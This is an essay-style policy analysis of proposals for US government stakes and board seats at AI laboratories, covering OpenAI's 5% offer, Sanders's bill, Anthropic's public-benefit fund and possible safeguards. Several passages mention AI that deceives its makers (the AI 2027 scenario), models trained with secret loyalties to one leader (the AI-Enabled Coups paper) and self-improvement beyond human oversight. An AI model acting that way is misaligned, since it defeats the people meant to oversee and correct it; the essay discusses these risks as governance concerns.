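OpenAI's suggestion became public in early July, when the *Financial Times* reported that the company was in early talks with the administration about a plan for each leading American laboratory to put 5% of its equity into one government vehicle. OpenAI's share would be worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). The plan is modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend.

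The published accounts of the offer mention no votes or board seats. Ordinary voting shares would carry little influence at OpenAI anyway, because the Foundation appoints its directors. Investors who spoke to Axios for *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* thought the offer looked like a publicity stunt. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* compared it to a hedge against something much larger, meaning Sanders's 50% proposal. Even if both descriptions are accurate, the plan could still pay people a dividend.

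Sam Altman first raised the idea with Trump in early 2025, according to a NOTUS report. By June 2026 Trump liked it, telling reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). The stakes he had in mind would be voluntary, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*.

It is unclear what the government would give in return. At Intel it converted grants into shares, but Semafor reported experts' doubts that this would work for AI laboratories, whose higher valuations would make a stake far more expensive. A deal would also probably need an act of Congress. The government's influence on the choice of a chief executive would depend less on the size of its stake than on whether it was a passive shareholder, as at Intel, or had a director and vetoes, as at U.S. Steel. No one in the administration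 has said which it wants.

Anthropic has supported public funds that own stakes in AI but has not offered the government a stake in the company. Amodei wrote in June that the challenge would be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits", Fortune (2026) reported. In July a source told Reuters that Anthropic and the Trump administration had not discussed a stake, according to The Standard's *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake*.

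In October, Anthropic announced its own plan in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). It would put 5% of its shares in a fund for public purposes, such as helping workers who lose income because of AI. The board could add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so it decides how to spend the money. Delaware law generally stops a company from voting its own stock through a subsidiary, so the fund should have no influence over who leads Anthropic.

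The findings in Sanders's bill cite OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as supporters of sharing AI's wealth, but none of the quoted statements supports a 50% stake or government directors.

### What a government would gain from a seat

The best reason to give governments a board seat is that dangerous models exist inside a company before they exist anywhere else. Trump's executive order of 2 June asks companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for a 30-day review before release, but a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it. Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic warned the same week that its systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight. Such a model could do harm even if it were never sold, and a director has the right to ask about it.

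Directors depend on management for information. Helen Toner has said that OpenAI's board learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. A law requiring companies to report alarming internal results would give that information to people who could test the model themselves. California took a step in that direction in 2025 with SB 53, which requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

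Supporters of seats can reply that a reporting law produces only the information it requires, while a government director in the boardroom can notice that the chief executive keeps changing the subject. That is true, but the other directors can notice it too, and doing so is already part of their job.

A narrower argument for a government seat is protection against espionage. A nominee from an intelligence agency would know what foreign services want and how they try to get it, and could warn the board about a chief executive who treated security as a nuisance. The company could get most of this benefit by choosing a former official with a security clearance, whom the agencies could brief. A serving official would also create a new risk by taking knowledge of the company's secrets back to an employer that foreign spies constantly attack. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had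 stolen the records of about 21.5 million people from its personnel office.

Sanders cares most about democratic accountability. He argues that companies built AI from the work of millions of people without asking them, and that a few billionaires should not decide its future "behind closed doors in Silicon Valley". But board meetings are also private, no matter who attends. Congress makes laws in public, and those laws apply to every company. Altman made a similar point when he wrote that citizens and their representatives "must make the rules".

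That position is convenient for the head of a company that Congress has barely regulated. A director can object to a decision the day it is made, while legislation can take years. The commission in Sanders's bill would also have to publish all its stockholder votes at least quarterly.

The actions of the commission's representatives on company boards would be harder to discover because of an apparent drafting mistake. The bill calls for an annual report on the positions taken by commissioners who sit on company boards, but another clause bars anyone on an AI company's board from being a commissioner. As written, the report would cover nobody. The representatives could vote to dismiss a chief executive, and the bill would not require them to explain their votes.

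### Owner, customer and regulator

A government that owned part of an AI company would want its shares to rise, its own purchases to be cheap, and the company's products to be safe, and these aims conflict. NBC Palm Springs reported that shortly before news of the 5% proposal, the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios pointed out that a stake would give officials a financial interest in such decisions. The gains can be large, as Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400% since the government bought in.

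A government stake in one laboratory gives officials a reason to prefer it to its competitors, for instance when deciding whose model needs another month of review. Supporters reasonably reply that the government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, a larger claim than a 5% shareholding, and is still considered able to regulate companies. But every profitable company pays tax, so the tax doesn't give officials the same reason to favor one laboratory over another.

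Taking the same share of every laboratory, as Sanders and OpenAI both suggest, removes that favouritism. But the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, objected that directors with the same official goals at competing companies would tend to vote alike. American competition law normally bars one person from serving on the boards of two competitors, for much the same reason. Sanders's bill bans the commission from coordinating rivals, but the think tank doubted that anyone could enforce this when every representative has the same instructions.

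The public can share in AI companies' profits without government board seats. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, responded to OpenAI's plan with "JUST. TAX. THEM." Hornstein reported in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some public pension plans also stood to profit from Anthropic's share sale. Such funds can pass gains from AI on to retired teachers, for example, and have no interest in export controls.

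The effect of a government seat on foreign customers is mostly guesswork. A German hospital might hesitate to send records to an American company with a Pentagon lawyer on its board. But American authorities can already demand data from American companies wherever they store it, so the seat would add little to the real risk. The seat might still matter because other countries could fairly judge the US government by the standard American politicians applied to the Chinese government's board seat at a ByteDance subsidiary.

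### Control of leaders

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed Sanders's bill in June on broader grounds. He warned in a post that nationalising AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). He wrote that a government that owned and controlled AI could use it to rewrite history, watch citizens, and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. He did not want America to beat China only to end up with a Chinese-style social credit system.

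Sacks was describing ownership with control, so his objection is strong against Sanders's 50% stake, which could give a federal commission control of the whole board at some companies, but weak against a 5% stake with no vote. Axios reported that he was also thinking of what Democrats might do with such stakes. A sensible test for any government seat is to imagine one's least favourite politician filling it.

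Supporters could point to Nvidia, where the White House helped to restore a chief executive without holding a board seat. If officials are going to influence these decisions anyway, it may be better for them to do it through a named director whose appointment is public. But even with a seat, the vice president could still call the other directors, and the government's director could then tell him how they had responded.

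The danger grows if AI becomes a source of political power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar from the research group Forethought, argues that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and civil servants, who sometimes refuse. Advanced AI could do much of their work, so a leader would no longer need their consent. The paper warns about AI systems that obey one person, secret loyalties trained into models, and small groups with sole access to the most capable systems. The person seizing power could be a head of state or the head of an AI company.

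This gives supporters of a seat a serious argument, since a government nominee might discover that a chief executive was having engineers build a model loyal to him. But a nominee whom the president can dismiss would find it hard to resist if the president wanted a model loyal to himself. The paper's remedies rely on spreading information and access among several institutions that can check one another, while a single director who reports to the White House would concentrate both in one institution. Sanders's commission, with lists from Congress and confirmation by the Senate, is closer to the paper's approach, at least when different parties control the presidency and Congress.

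*AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors (2025), includes a dispute over government control of an AI company. In October 2027, a leaked memo reveals that the newest model from OpenBrain, a fictional laboratory, may be deceiving its makers. The government sets up an oversight committee of officials and company leaders. The White House considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but drops the idea after employees protest.

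A story isn't evidence that this will happen, but its reason for the White House backing down is believable, since employees' threats to leave got Altman reinstated in 2023. That protection may not last. If AI systems come to do most of a laboratory's research, a government could install its own chief executive and lose much less when the staff walked out. In the story, the committee stays in place and decides, without Congress or the public, whether to keep using the suspect model. Its decision determines which of the two endings follows.

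### Oversight without a vote

A government could put an observer on the board instead of a director. The company could ask the observer to leave when the directors discussed the chief executive's future. Observers' obligations come mostly from a contract, so they can report to an agency whatever the contract allows, without claiming to serve only the company. Even a seat without a vote can cause suspicion. Microsoft became an observer on OpenAI's board after Altman's return and gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

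The Trump administration has so far relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies, which don't require a board seat. Companies signed a set of these commitments, the Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to check against.

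The safety teams will see more every day than any director could, but they work for the company, and a chief executive they embarrass may be able to reassign them. Auditors are more independent, but the company hires and presumably pays them. Accounting had the same problem. Since the scandals at Enron and other companies, American law has put a listed company's auditors under a committee of independent directors instead of its managers. The same rule would suit AI auditors.

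An auditor could end a chief executive's career without a board vote of its own. If the auditor reported that the chief executive had hidden safety test results, every director could read the report, check it and question the auditor. They could do none of this with a private warning from an intelligence agency.

A government can even remove executives without joining the board, as American banking shows. Regulators keep examiners at the largest banks year-round. They can seek to remove a banker who breaks the law or behaves recklessly, but they have to give reasons, and the banker can demand a hearing and then go to court. No comparable federal law covers AI companies. Such a law would give officials a frightening power, but it would also give executives more protection than Huang or Intel's Lip-Bu Tan had when the president commented on them.

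### Safeguards for a government seat

Two of the six safeguards below, for a country that wants a government director anyway, come from Sanders's bill. The other four are inferences from practice elsewhere, and no named author has proposed them for AI companies.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Published appointment terms | Outsiders can't tell who could replace the director, or why | Inferred from the 1962 law that created Comsat |
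| A remit limited to security | The director uses the seat for trade policy or party politics | Inferred from security committees at foreign-owned defence contractors |
| Recusal from choosing leaders | The government installs or protects a chief executive | Inferred from the Federal Reserve Banks |
| A written record of government contacts | Officials press the board in private | Inferred from lobbying rules at the Federal Communications Commission |
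| Disclosure of holdings | The director profits from the decision | Proposed by Sanders in a stricter form, for commissioners |
| Fixed terms | A superior punishes a vote by ending the appointment | Proposed by Sanders, for commissioners |

An AI company's charter could bar a government director from helping to choose the company's leaders, above all the chief executive. The regional Federal Reserve Banks have a similar rule. Each has nine directors, three of whom represent commercial banks. Since 2010 those three have had no part in choosing the bank's president, because Congress didn't want bankers to pick one of their own supervisors. At an AI company, the government director would have to leave the room before the vote, not just abstain. The rule should also cover the nominating committee.

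An awkward exception is when the government knows that the chief executive is working with a foreign intelligence service, because the board needs to hear it. The director could present the evidence, answer questions and then leave.

A remit limited to security would be difficult to apply at an AI company, because almost every important decision there affects security. At a defence contractor, the committee can at least check whether a document is classified. An AI company would need a list of security matters, perhaps covering model theft, foreign access and tests for dangerous capabilities, with everything else left to the other directors.

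The Federal Communications Commission requires people who lobby it on many pending decisions to file a note of the meeting and their arguments. A board could keep a similar log of calls from officials, with the date, the caller and the request. If the subject was secret, the log could record that the call took place and leave the details to directors with clearances. Such a log would have shown who gave Nvidia's board its assurances, which Senator Elizabeth Warren asked about. It would also be of some use at companies with no government director.

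Sanders's bill would require commissioners to sell any shares in AI companies, put their other equity investments in a blind trust, and wait five years after leaving before working at an AI company. These rules would not apply to the representatives who would sit on the boards and vote on the chief executive. A simple amendment could extend the rules to them.

The bill gives the representatives no fixed terms, so the commission could presumably replace one whose votes it disliked. Commissioners would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The law protects members of the Federal Trade Commission with the same wording, but Trump dismissed two of them in March 2025.
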